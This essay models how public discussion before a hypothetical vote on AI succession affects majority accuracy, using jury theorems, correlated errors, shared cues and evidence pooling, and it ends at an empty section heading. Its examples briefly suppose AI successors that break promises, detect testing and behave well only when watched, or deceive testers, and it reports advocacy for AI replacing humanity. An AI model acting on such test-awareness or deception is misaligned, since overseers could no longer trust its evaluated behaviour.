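# Whether Public Deliberation Before a Vote on AI Succession Improves Judgment or Correlates Errors

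## The vote and the two effects of discussion

AI succession is a deliberate handover of the future to AI systems that replace humanity or take over its governing role. The idea has gained supporters among technologists over the past decade, and by late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing about it in public. If the public had to vote on it, people would presumably discuss it first. Discussion could make each voter more likely to judge correctly, but it could also lead voters into the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter because a large electorate protects against error only when its members err in different directions.

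### Who wants AI succession and who opposes it

The most committed supporters of AI succession want AI to replace humanity. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, gathered some of them at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far above humans that people would want it to take their place. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, as did people from think tanks involved in US government policy on AI. The journalist Sigal Samuel also attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further than humans have, and have experiences better than any human can imagine, he thinks people should consider letting it do so.

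Richard Sutton, who received computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, in 2025, compares AIs to children and says parents do not want a button that switches a child off for doing wrong. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a more cautious case in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to save it. They favor artificial heirs only if something else, such as a ruined climate or an incurable virus, is about to wipe humans out.

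In a milder and more widely supported kind of succession, humans survive, comfortably if all goes well, and AI systems decide where civilization goes. Teslo (2026) opposes this "handover" in *Handing over humanity*, but reports that people in San Francisco's AI circles often count it among the better outcomes. She reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring a strong form of it, in which people should let a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit once they are satisfied that it is fully aligned, meaning that it reliably has the values they want it to have.

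This became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and thought that in many cases it should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had spoken out against a handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) covered a post in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios, which had published the story, stood by it.

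Other critics dispute the reasoning behind succession. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover, but he knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

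The American public seems to be firmly on the critics' side. The polling firm Blue Rose Research presented the industry's hopeful scenarios to about 2,000 adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) summarizes the results: some 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. If Americans voted tomorrow, they would probably reject AI succession. The poll doesn't show whether they would be right to, or what they would think after a long public debate.

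### The ballot

No country has scheduled a vote on AI succession, but the worry behind the idea is real. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity is supposed to play. The closest existing proposal is probably the political theorist Hélène Landemore's call, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast AI should advance, which is a smaller question than succession.

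In the hypothetical vote considered here, the ballot describes a single plan, specifying which AI systems would take over, what powers they would have, and what would happen to the humans alive at the time. Each voter casts one secret yes-or-no vote, and the majority decides. People could vote again ten or a hundred years after a "no", but they could not reverse a "yes", which is one reason such a vote might need special procedures.

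The ballot has to describe a particular plan because people who talk about the end of humanity often want different things. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many who reject succession by AI still want posthumans to displace the biological species, as long as they themselves become the posthumans, for example by uploading their minds to computers. That plan would raise other questions, such as whether an upload is the same person as the original, so it would need its own ballot.

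### What a voter would have to judge

Four questions stand behind the yes or no:

- Would the successors be conscious? This is a factual question.
- Would their lives go well? This is partly factual and partly moral.
- Would they keep their promises to humans? This is factual.
- Could it be right for them to replace humans, even if all of that turned out well? This is moral.

Whether the successors would be conscious is a factual question, because they would either have experiences or lack them, whatever anyone believed. It is hard to answer because no test for machine consciousness is generally accepted. How much the answer matters is a moral question. Faggella argues that an unconscious successor would be a catastrophe, since the flame would go out. Lavazza and Vilaça ask that heirs be at least sentient or rational, and they see some worth in preserving human knowledge and skills even in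 heirs that feel nothing.

To judge whether the successors' lives would go well, a voter needs facts about what they would experience and want, as well as a view of what makes a life good. Someone who cares only about pleasure could approve of a future that would horrify someone who cares about freedom or achievement, even if the two agreed on every fact about it.

The question about promises is hard to answer because it requires a prediction. The plan might guarantee that humans keep their homes, their income and some territory, but no human court or army could enforce these guarantees after the handover. Voters would have to infer how the systems will behave with unchecked power from how they behaved without it. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

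Even if all the facts turned out to be favorable, philosophers would still disagree about replacement, because they disagree about what makes human extinction bad. Some hold that it is bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short, so it would be no tragedy if people simply chose to have no more children. Derek Parfit thought the loss of the future was far worse. His view can support succession, although it might seem to count heavily against it, because AI successors with good lives might supply the value that would otherwise be missing. Amodei wrote that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security, an objection that doesn't depend on any of these views. A voter who treats Amodei's principle as absolute can reject a full handover without knowing anything about the machines.

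Suppose a voter thinks a "yes" requires favourable answers to all four questions, and she is 70 percent confident that each answer is favourable, given that the earlier ones are. Her confidence in the whole plan should be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, so she should vote no. Judging by his remarks, Sutton would not insist on the promises, so his standard for a "yes" is lower. Two voters with the same evidence can therefore vote differently because they disagree about which questions count.

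### What a correct answer could be

Discussion can improve a vote only if the vote can be right or wrong. A criminal verdict clearly can be, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and the verdict doesn't change that. In a vote on AI succession, "correct" can mean one of two things.

A vote can be called correct if it matches a fact that holds independently of the vote, namely whether the plan is better or worse than keeping humans in charge. Voters are then trying to find out which it is. Anyone who believes that moral questions have true answers can take this view. So can someone who makes the more modest claim that nearly everyone's values would condemn the plan if the successors turned out to be unfeeling or treacherous. On that claim, the correct vote depends mostly on the facts about the successors, much as a correct court ruling depends on what the defendant did.

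A correct vote can also mean the one a voter would cast if she had full information and had thought the matter through. The political scientist Robert Luskin and colleagues call the view she would then hold a "full-consideration attitude". On this account, she errs when her actual vote differs from the vote that view would lead her to cast. This standard doesn't require a moral truth, but the correct vote may differ from person to person, because two people could reflect on the same evidence for years and reach opposite conclusions.

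Some people think there are no moral facts, and also no fact about what someone would think on full reflection, because her conclusion would depend on which arguments she happened to hear first. They can still ask whether discussion gives voters more accurate beliefs about how the successors would behave. They may also value the vote for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as people's right to a say in their own future. But they can't claim that discussion moved the final yes or no closer to the correct answer, because they don't think there is one.

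### Competence, independence and the jury theorem

The case for trusting a large electorate goes back to the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same competence, which is the probability that a voter picks the correct option, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes independence, which means that, given which option is correct, one voter's error gives no information about whether another voter has erred. Under these assumptions, majority accuracy, the probability that the majority picks the correct option, rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

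Three voters are enough to see how this works. Give each a competence of 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, already better than any of its members. With 101 such voters the same sum runs over every case in which at least 51 are right:

majority accuracy = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

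Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted slightly towards the correct option. One toss is unreliable, but over many tosses the share of correct ones settles near 60 percent, which is a majority. If competence is 0.4 instead, the 101 voters pick the correct option only about 2 percent of the time.

The independence condition applies to voters' mistakes, so independent voters can still agree. If "no" is correct and everyone is fairly competent, most will vote no because they are all tracking the truth. In the version of the theorem that distinguishes this agreement from shared mistakes, competence means doing better than chance whichever option is correct. A person who would vote no on any plan is right if "no" is correct and wrong if "yes" is, so her vote adds no information. Some of the Americans who told Blue Rose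 that they reject an AI-run world may be voters of this kind, and others may have weighed the matter carefully, but a poll of opinions can't distinguish them.

If "correct" means each voter's own full-consideration attitude, the theorem no longer applies directly, because there is no single option that everyone is trying to find. A larger electorate still helps, though less. Suppose that on full consideration 55 percent of voters would say no and 45 percent yes, and that each has a 0.6 chance of voting that way. The expected share of "no" votes is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 51 percent, so a ten-point lead shrinks to two. In a very large electorate with independent errors, a two-point lead is enough, but a fairly small mistake shared by many voters could reverse the result.

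Discussion affects both of the theorem's assumptions. It can raise competence, since people learn new facts and hear objections to arguments they had taken for granted. Small gains in individual competence can make a group's majority much more accurate. If discussion raises the competence of 101 independent voters from 0.55 to 0.6, majority accuracy rises from about 0.84 to about 0.98.

That calculation assumes that discussion leaves independence unchanged, but discussion may well reduce it. Voters' errors are seldom independent even when the voters never meet. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Jury Theorems* lists common causes that push many votes the same way, including shared evidence, concepts and surroundings. A secret ballot keeps one person's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't remove these common causes, and discussion adds more. People who attend the same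 meeting read the same briefing and hear the same persuasive speaker. If all 101 voters adopt that speaker's opinion, the majority is exactly as reliable as the speaker.

A single remark can improve voters' judgment or correlate their errors. Suppose an engineer tells a public meeting that the proposed successors broke their promises in a trial run. Everyone in the hall can now judge the plan better if the trial was sound. But if the trial was badly designed, they all now share a false belief, and counting their votes will not cancel out the error.

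## How correlated errors cancel the benefit of numbers

The usual measure of voters' tendency to err together is the correlation between their votes, written ρ (rho). A correct vote scores 1 and an incorrect vote scores 0. The correlation between two voters is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Even a correlation too small to notice can cancel most of the benefit of a large electorate.

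### The effective number of votes

Suppose each of n voters has competence p. A single vote has variance p(1 − p), a measure of how far it tends to fall from its average. The outcome depends on the share of votes that are correct. If the voters are independent, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the share settles near p.

Correlation adds a term that doesn't shrink. An electorate contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters, and each pair adds ρp(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct votes. Turning that number into a share divides its variance by n²:

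variance of the share = [n × p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × ρp(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of votes. If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, ρ is the average over all pairs.

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, 101 voters are worth about 50 independent ones, 10,000 are worth about 99, and 100 million are worth about 100. Yet this correlation is tiny. If competence is 0.6, learning that one voter was right raises the probability that another was right to only 0.604.

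### Following a shared cue

The formula doesn't explain where the correlation comes from. It could come from a shared cue, a single source that many voters follow instead of their own judgment. In a vote on AI succession, the cue might be a famous scientist, a chatbot or an official report on whether the successors keep their promises. Boland, Proschan and Tong added such a source, which they called an opinion leader, to the jury theorem in 1989. According to Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026), their opinion leader is exactly as competent as an ordinary voter. Spiekermann and Goodin later let the leader's competence differ from the voters'.

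Let the cue point to the correct option with probability q. A share c of the voters follow it, and the rest judge independently with competence p, which is above one half. In a large electorate there are two cases:

- If the cue is right, the share of correct votes is c + (1 − c)p, which is always a majority.
- If the cue is wrong, all its followers are wrong too, and the share of correct votes is only (1 − c)p.

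The majority is therefore right despite a wrong cue only if (1 − c)p is greater than one half, that is, if c is below 1 − 1/(2p). Below this threshold, majority accuracy is nearly 1. Above it, the majority is right exactly when the cue is right, so its accuracy is q.

The threshold is low. For p = 0.6 it is one sixth of the voters, and for p = 0.7 it is about 29 percent. On a very hard question, where independent voters are right only 51 percent of the time, a cue can decide the result if just 2 percent of voters follow it. If more than half the electorate follows a wrong cue, the wrong answer wins even if the independent voters never err.

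Boland and colleagues proved that one highly influential source can cap the accuracy of an electorate of any size, according to the summary in Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. In their setting q equals p, so above the threshold millions of voters are no more reliable than one. Karge shows that the correlation between two votes is then simply c². With p = 0.6, a correlation just above 0.028 is enough to bring the whole electorate down to an accuracy of 0.6. (An electorate that shares a small stock of evidence faces a similar ceiling, even if nobody in it follows a leader.)

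### Better voters, worse majority

Suppose the cue is right with probability q = 0.7. Before any discussion, 10 percent of voters follow the cue, and the rest vote independently, each with a 0.6 probability of being right. A voter picked at random is right with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.61. If the cue is wrong, about 54 percent of voters (0.9 × 0.6) still vote correctly, so the majority in a large electorate is nearly certain to be right whether or not the cue is.

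A long public debate then raises the competence of independent voters to 0.7, but it also makes the cue better known, and 30 percent of voters now follow it. The average voter is right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.70. But if the cue is wrong, only 49 percent of voters (0.7 × 0.7) vote correctly, so the majority is wrong too. Majority accuracy has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.7, although no voter has become less reliable and most have become more reliable.

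The correlation between votes shows what went wrong. Two votes vary together only when both voters follow the cue, which happens with probability c². Karge's formula divides the resulting covariance by the variance of a single vote:

ρ = c² × q(1 − q) / [μ(1 − μ)], where μ = cq + (1 − c)p is the average voter's competence

Before the debate, this gives 0.01 × 0.21 / 0.238, or about 0.009. After it, this gives 0.09 × 0.21 / 0.21, or 0.09. The highest possible effective number of votes drops from about 113 to about 11.

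These results don't require a national electorate. Before the debate, about 1,100 voters are enough to guarantee 99 percent accuracy, according to a lower bound Karge takes from earlier work with colleagues. In a group of 101 people, where chance matters more, the debate would lower majority accuracy from about 94 percent to 83 percent.

Slightly different numbers give the opposite result. The cue's accuracy is still 0.7, but independent voters now begin with a competence of only 0.55, and 20 percent of the electorate already follows the cue. A wrong cue then leaves 44 percent voting correctly, so the majority is right only when the cue is, and its accuracy is 0.7. If the debate raises independent competence to 0.7 and the share of followers to 25 percent, a wrong cue leaves 52.5 percent voting correctly. The majority becomes nearly certain to be right, even though the correlation between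 votes has almost doubled.

| Electorate | p | c | Average voter | Correct votes if the cue is wrong | Correlation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate does harm: before | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.009 | nearly 1 |
| Debate does harm: after | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 49% | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Debate helps: before | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 44% | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Debate helps: after | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 0.06 | nearly 1 |

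In both examples the average voter ends up with a competence of 0.70. Majority accuracy differs only because the share of followers differs by five percentage points. Someone who measured only how well individual voters judged would conclude that both debates had succeeded.

The example also illustrates what *Jury Theorems* calls the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Errors caused by a common source become independent again once that source is held fixed. If we know that the cue is wrong, one voter's mistake gives no further information about another's. But after the harmful debate, voters facing a wrong cue have an average competence of 0.49. Because this is below one half, the jury theorem implies that a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong.

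A cue can also make the majority more accurate. If independent voters each have a 0.45 chance of being right, because the question misleads most people, the majority in a large electorate is almost always wrong. If 10 percent of them instead follow a cue that is right 70 percent of the time, then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50.5 percent, vote correctly when the cue is right, and majority accuracy rises from almost 0 to 0.7. Whether following a cue does harm therefore depends on how accurate the voters are without it and how accurate the cue is. A more accurate cue also helps, which is one argument for using a mini-public, a small, randomly chosen body of citizens that deliberates on behalf of everyone, as the cue.

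### What correlation leaves open

The shared-cue model describes one way of being correlated. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a guarantee that covers any pattern of dependence, provided that average competence is above one half. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it as follows. Let d be the number of votes by which the expected correct vote exceeds half the electorate, and let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes, including all the covariances between pairs. Then

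majority accuracy ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

In a large electorate, the harmful debate reduces the lower bound from 0.85 to 0.68. The bound is far too low before the debate, when the true figure is nearly 1, but close afterward, when the true figure is 0.70.

Ladha's formula also shows that negative correlation helps, since it lowers σ². In an extreme example from Arrhenius and Markström, exactly a bare majority of an odd number of voters is always right, and chance decides which voters those are. Each voter is barely better than a coin toss, but the majority never errs because every wrong vote is offset by a right one. Real electorates won't be so neatly arranged, but people who read different newspapers and distrust different experts may at least avoid making the same mistakes.

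Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that competence and pairwise correlation don't determine majority accuracy. Three voters are enough to show this, as Mulligan notes in *Optimizing political influence* (2022). If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. But if all three are right 28 percent of the time, exactly two 24 percent and exactly one 48 percent, the majority is right only 52 percent of the time, even though each voter is still right 60 percent of the time and each pair is still uncorrelated. If instead all three are right 12 percent of the time, exactly two 72 percent and none 16 percent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. The results differ because of how all three votes vary together, which pairwise correlations don't measure.

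Two large electorates can have the same average competence and the same correlation between votes, yet differ in how often the majority is right. Suppose competence is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.01 in both. In the first, 10 percent of voters follow a shared cue that is right 60 percent of the time, and the rest vote independently. The majority is nearly always right, because 54 percent still vote correctly when the cue is wrong. In the second, nobody follows a cue, but one question in seven is misleading. Competence is 0.48 on the misleading questions and 0.62 on the others. The majority is wrong about every misleading question, so its accuracy is six sevenths, or about 0.86.

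The effective number of votes is 100 in both electorates. This number correctly describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it doesn't give the probability that the majority is right without further assumptions. Kaniovski responded by computing the best and worst majority accuracy possible for a given competence and correlation. For a vote on AI succession, the worst case deserves more attention than usual, because a mistaken "yes" would be permanent.

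### When a large electorate stays accurate

Correlated errors do not always limit a majority's accuracy. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that, as the population grows, majority accuracy still approaches certainty if the average covariance between voters' errors falls to zero and every voter leans towards the correct answer by some minimum margin. The proof uses the variance calculation above. As the average covariance falls to zero, so does the variance of the vote share, and the share ends up on the correct side of one half.

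Local influence can meet this condition. Suppose 100 million citizens live in closed circles of 1,000 people, and everyone in a circle always votes alike. The effective number of votes is still 100,000. Pivato extends the argument to realistic social networks, including many in which a few people have an enormous number of contacts, as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. But if 30 percent of voters follow a national cue however large the electorate grows, the average covariance doesn't shrink. The majority can still be accurate in such cases, as the electorate with 10 percent followers shows, because vanishing covariance is sufficient for accuracy but not necessary.

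Pivato also models deliberation directly. Each person replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and other people's, perhaps repeatedly. If each person's total influence on everyone else stays within a limit that doesn't grow with the population, an electorate that would have found the truth before deliberating will still find it afterwards. The model shows that mutual influence alone need not ruin a group's judgment, but it can't show that deliberation improves judgment, because it leaves out learning.

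This result doesn't directly apply to a yes-or-no ballot, because the theorem covers opinions that voters can average and then report in graded form. Mulligan describes three jurors in a civil case, two of whom give the plaintiff's side a probability of 0.4 and one 0.9. If they voted at once, the plaintiff would lose by two votes to one. If each first moves to the group's average of about 0.57, the plaintiff wins unanimously. The average opinion hasn't changed, so a vote that counted degrees of confidence would give the same result before and after. A yes-or-no ballot gives opposite results before and after averaging, and it is unclear which is better.

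Pivato doubts that modern democracies satisfy his conditions. People seek out others who agree with them, and a few companies supply most of the news.

### Stubborn leaders and learning juries

Braha and de Aguiar study a society in which influence is concentrated in a few leaders who never change their minds. The other voters begin with no reliable information. One of them repeatedly picks a leader or another ordinary voter at random and copies that person's current choice or, with some probability, makes the opposite choice. After a long time, everyone votes.

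In their example, three of five leaders support the correct option. If voters always copy, each ordinary voter is right with probability 3/5. If they copied only the leaders, their errors would be independent, and the majority of a large electorate would be almost certainly right. When they also copy one another, the model's equations give a correlation of 1/6 between any two votes, and the majority is right with probability 11/16, or about 0.69. Copying one another therefore removes most of the benefit of numbers, even though each voter is as competent as before.

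If voters sometimes do the opposite of what they see, the fixed group of leaders loses its influence in a very large electorate, and both the individual voter and the majority become no more accurate than a coin toss. In simulations, networks dominated by a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly talked to those nearby.

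This is a pessimistic model of public debate, because nobody in it gives a reason or examines evidence. It isolates the harm from imitation, and estimating the net effect of deliberation requires a model in which voters can also learn.

*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models how competence and correlation change together in small groups. Jurors start out independent and slightly better than chance. Experience raises each juror's competence towards a maximum set by the difficulty of the question. Meanwhile, the jurors form a consensus, which the model represents as a growing correlation between their judgments. Consensus forms faster when jurors are more competent. It holds back individual learning, but decays as new evidence arrives.

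Suppose the maximum competence is 0.8, which someone learning alone eventually reaches. In the baseline version, where all four processes run at the same rate, members of a three-person jury end up with a competence of 0.61, and members of a seven-person jury with 0.73. The model's formula for majority accuracy then gives about 0.63 for three jurors, 0.78 for five and 0.86 for seven, so only the seven-person jury beats the single learner. Kaniovski and Zaigraev prove that, at the baseline rates, juries of three or five always end up worse than a single learner for any maximum competence below 1. Juries of seven or more can do better unless the question is extremely hard or extremely easy.

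The model assumes that consensus harms learning, and its results depend heavily on baseline rates that are not estimated from real juries. Members of a three-person jury reach an accuracy of 0.76 if consensus decays ten times faster, but fall to 0.15, far below chance, if it does ten times as much damage. Kaniovski and Zaigraev regard the model as better suited to committees than to electorates because it permits only very weak correlations in large groups. It is therefore more informative about small discussion groups than about a national vote.

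Mulligan asks how much influence one opinion leader should exert when influence makes other voters both more competent and more dependent on one another. In his model, a leader who cares only about the accuracy of the result should sometimes stay silent and sometimes speak up, but should never exert unlimited influence. In the shared-cue example, if the debate had stopped with 28 percent of voters following the cue, a majority of 50.4 percent would still have voted correctly when the cue was wrong.

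## How discussion pools scattered evidence, and when it misleads

In most of the models above, voters influence one another without giving reasons. In real discussion, people also share evidence. A voter who learns why her neighbour opposes a plan can combine the neighbour's facts with her own. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model this exchange and ask when it makes a majority more accurate.

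### Sharing and absorbing

The model has two options, each equally likely to be correct, and a fixed set S of sources that bear on the choice, which can be facts, arguments or personal experiences. Each source supplies a number, its evidence, which is positive if it favours one option and negative if it favours the other. The further the number is from zero, the stronger the evidence. The number is drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 if the positive option is correct and on −1 if the negative option is correct. The curve's standard deviation, σ, measures how noisy the sources are. With σ = 2, a single source favours the correct option about 69 percent of the time.

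The process then has four steps:

1. Each voter starts with some of the sources. Chance decides which ones, independently for each voter and source.
2. Each voter shares each source she holds with some probability.
3. Once anyone has shared a source, every voter who lacked it absorbs it with some probability.
4. Each voter adds up the evidence she now holds and votes for the option that the total favours. The majority decides.

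In this model, sharing can fail because some things are hard to put into words, and absorbing can fail because a listener is distracted or doesn't follow, but nobody lies, forgets or reasons badly. Voters do best by adding up the evidence they have, because each source shifts the log odds by an amount proportional to its evidence, and these shifts add. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that every voter's opinion is rational in this sense both before and after discussion, so any harm from discussion comes from the way evidence spreads.

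### Three ways a vote wastes evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the problem using three voters and three sources. Suppose the vote is on AI succession and positive numbers favour "yes". Source 1 is a well-known trial in which the successors kept their promises (+1). Source 2 is a philosopher's argument that they are probably not conscious (−0.5). Source 3 is an engineer's log of another trial, in which they broke their promises (−2). The evidence sums to −1.5, which favours "no".

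| Voter | Sources before | Total | Vote | Sources after | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | yes | 1, 2 | +0.5 | yes |
| B | 1, 2 | +0.5 | yes | 1, 2, 3 | −1.5 | no |
| C | 3 | −2 | no | 1, 2, 3 | −1.5 | no |

Before discussion, the majority votes yes, against the balance of the evidence. One reason is that the vote overcounts widely known evidence. The well-known trial sways two voters and the engineer's log only one, although the log is twice as strong. Another is that C's vote counts the same as A's or B's, although she knows more and has better grounds for her opinion.

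Either failure can produce a bad decision on its own. If each of the three voters held one private source, worth +0.5, +0.5 and −2, all the sources would be equally widespread, but the majority would still vote yes when the combined evidence favours no.

The third failure concerns evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose source 3 were instead a finding that the successors can tell when someone is testing them. By itself, this finding gives little reason to accept or reject the plan. Combined with the successful trial, it suggests that the successors may have behaved well because they knew people were watching. A and B know about the trial and C knows about the finding, so nobody can draw this conclusion. Two pieces of evidence can even each support the wrong decision when together they support the right one. In an example that Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt from Barelli and colleagues,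 a group wants to accept a political candidate only if she is a moderate. One member has seen a sign that she is far to the left, and another has seen a sign that she is far to the right. Each would reject her, but the two signs together suggest that she is near the centre.

In the table, discussion changes the majority vote to no, because B and C learn everything and A learns about the philosopher's argument. Dietrich and Spiekermann measure overcounting by how much the number of people holding a source varies across sources, relative to the average for each pair. Discussion lowers this index from 0.44 to 0.27, and lowers a similar index for differences in the strength of voters' evidence from 0.84 to 0.67.

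Discussion reduces the third failure most reliably. The basic model rules that failure out by assuming that sources are independent once we know which option is correct, but a more general version allows it. For the general version, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that discussion never creates a new failure of this kind among sources the group already held, provided that nobody loses evidence during discussion.

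### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a single person held every source. If the positive option is correct, the sum of her evidence has mean |S|, the number of sources, and standard deviation σ√|S|. The probability that the sum is positive, and that she is therefore right, is

ceiling = Φ(√|S| / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For five sources and σ = 2, this gives Φ(1.118), or 0.868. No electorate of any size can do better in this model, with or without discussion, because all the evidence there is can still point the wrong way. Ten such sources would raise the ceiling to 0.94 and twenty to 0.99. Doubling the noise of the original five would lower it to 0.71.

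Dietrich and Spiekermann prove two jury theorems about how close a majority can come to this ceiling. The first covers groups that vote without discussion. Their accuracy stays below the ceiling if there is some source that no voter is certain to hold. It approaches the ceiling as the group grows if every voter holds every source with a probability that exceeds 2^(−1/|S|) by some fixed margin, where |S| is the number of sources. At this threshold, a voter has an even chance of holding all the sources, so above it most voters in a large group hold them all. With five sources, the threshold is 0.87, which is very demanding.

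The second theorem covers groups that discuss first. A voter now has two chances to acquire a source, and fails only if she neither starts with it nor absorbs it. Accuracy approaches the ceiling if

(1 − access probability) × (1 − absorbing probability) < 1 − 2^(−1/|S|)

by some fixed margin for every voter and source, and if new members of the group keep contributing what they know. For five sources the right-hand side is 0.129. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, voters start with each source with probability 0.2 and absorb each one they hear about with probability 0.85, so the product is 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12. Before discussion only about 3 voters in 10,000 hold all five sources. After it, in a large group, about 53 percent do.

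A group can fall short of the ceiling because some sources are unknown to everyone in it, or because the vote makes poor use of the sources its members have. Adding people helps with the first problem. With an access probability of 0.2, there is a 13 percent chance that nobody in a group of nine has a given source, but in a country of millions somebody almost certainly does. In the basic model, discussion can help only with the second problem, because it spreads sources that members already have and doesn't uncover new ones. Discussion can therefore reduce the shortfall that remains in a national vote.

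Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe an extension in which hearing two arguments can lead someone to think of a third. Discussion could then supply missing sources too, but the group still couldn't exceed the ceiling, which already counts every source in S. For a vote on AI succession, where evidence is scarce, only new evidence, such as another trial of the successors, would raise that ceiling.

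### Four ways discussion does harm

Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated groups of nine people to see what happens away from the limit. They usually used five sources and σ = 2, and ran the simulation a million times for each combination of probabilities. Discussion made the majority more accurate in all the baseline cases they report, in which everyone shares a good deal and no person or source has an advantage. Outside these cases, they found four basic ways that discussion makes the majority less accurate, all by increasing overcounting.

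Sharing evidence can make individuals more accurate but the majority less accurate when each person starts with evidence nobody else has. Suppose nine people hold one source each. Each person is right 69 percent of the time, and the majority is right 89 percent of the time. If one person shares her source and everyone takes it into account, the other eight each have two sources and are right 76 percent of the time. But the majority's accuracy falls to about 80 percent, because the shared source affects all nine votes while each of the others affects only one.

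The loss is easier to see in a very large electorate, where the majority is almost certain to be right before discussion. Once everyone has absorbed the common source, each voter adds it to private evidence that averages +1 if the positive option is correct. The majority is then wrong whenever the common source is below −1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The common source works much like the shared cue of the previous section, although here every voter weighs it correctly. Discussion did harm because it stopped after one source. If all nine people in the small group had shared and absorbed everything, they would have reached their ceiling of 93 percent.

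This first case is essentially Condorcet's own setting, in which voters' errors are independent because their evidence is. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that classic jury models are "stacked" against deliberation. Each voter in those models has a separate piece of evidence, so the total evidence grows with the electorate and a large majority hardly needs to talk. A hundred million voters would need a hundred million independent pieces of evidence about the successors. Real voters would rely on a few trials and well-known arguments, and many would rely on the same ones. This is a good reason not to assume that debate would deprive a country of the near-certainty these models predict for a large independent electorate, but it doesn't show that the debate would go well.

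The second harmful case is when people rarely share evidence but readily absorb what others share. If nine people each hold each of five sources with probability 0.2 and share what they hold with probability 0.1, then on average fewer than one source comes up, but any that does spreads to nearly everyone. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, the only source anyone shares is misleading, and it turns a correct majority into an incorrect one even though the five sources together support the correct answer.

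In the third case, some sources are much easier to share than others, and in the fourth, some are much easier to understand. A recording of an AI system comforting a dying patient is easy to share and understand. A statistical audit of how often the system deceived its testers may be better evidence, but it is hard to share and understand, so it reaches only a few voters while the recording reaches nearly all of them.

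Low sharing is mainly a problem for small groups. With the same probabilities, almost every source would come up at least once in a group of a thousand people. Uneven absorption persists as the group grows, so it is probably the greater danger in a national debate, where nobody can follow everything others say.

Overcounting also tends to reinforce itself, because a source that many people hold is more likely to come up and so to reach those who lack it. Differences in how much voters know, by contrast, usually shrink, because discussion lets the less informed catch up. In the rare simulations where these differences grew, the majority became less accurate only if overcounting grew too. Slides by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), from an earlier stage of the work, list a fifth harmful case, in which one member shares everything and the others share nothing. This also does harm through overcounting,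 although a person, rather than a source, has the advantage.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend discussion in which everyone contributes substantially and no source has an advantage. They conjecture that such discussion helps from any plausible starting point, and they support this with simulations of small groups but do not prove it.

### When only dissenters speak

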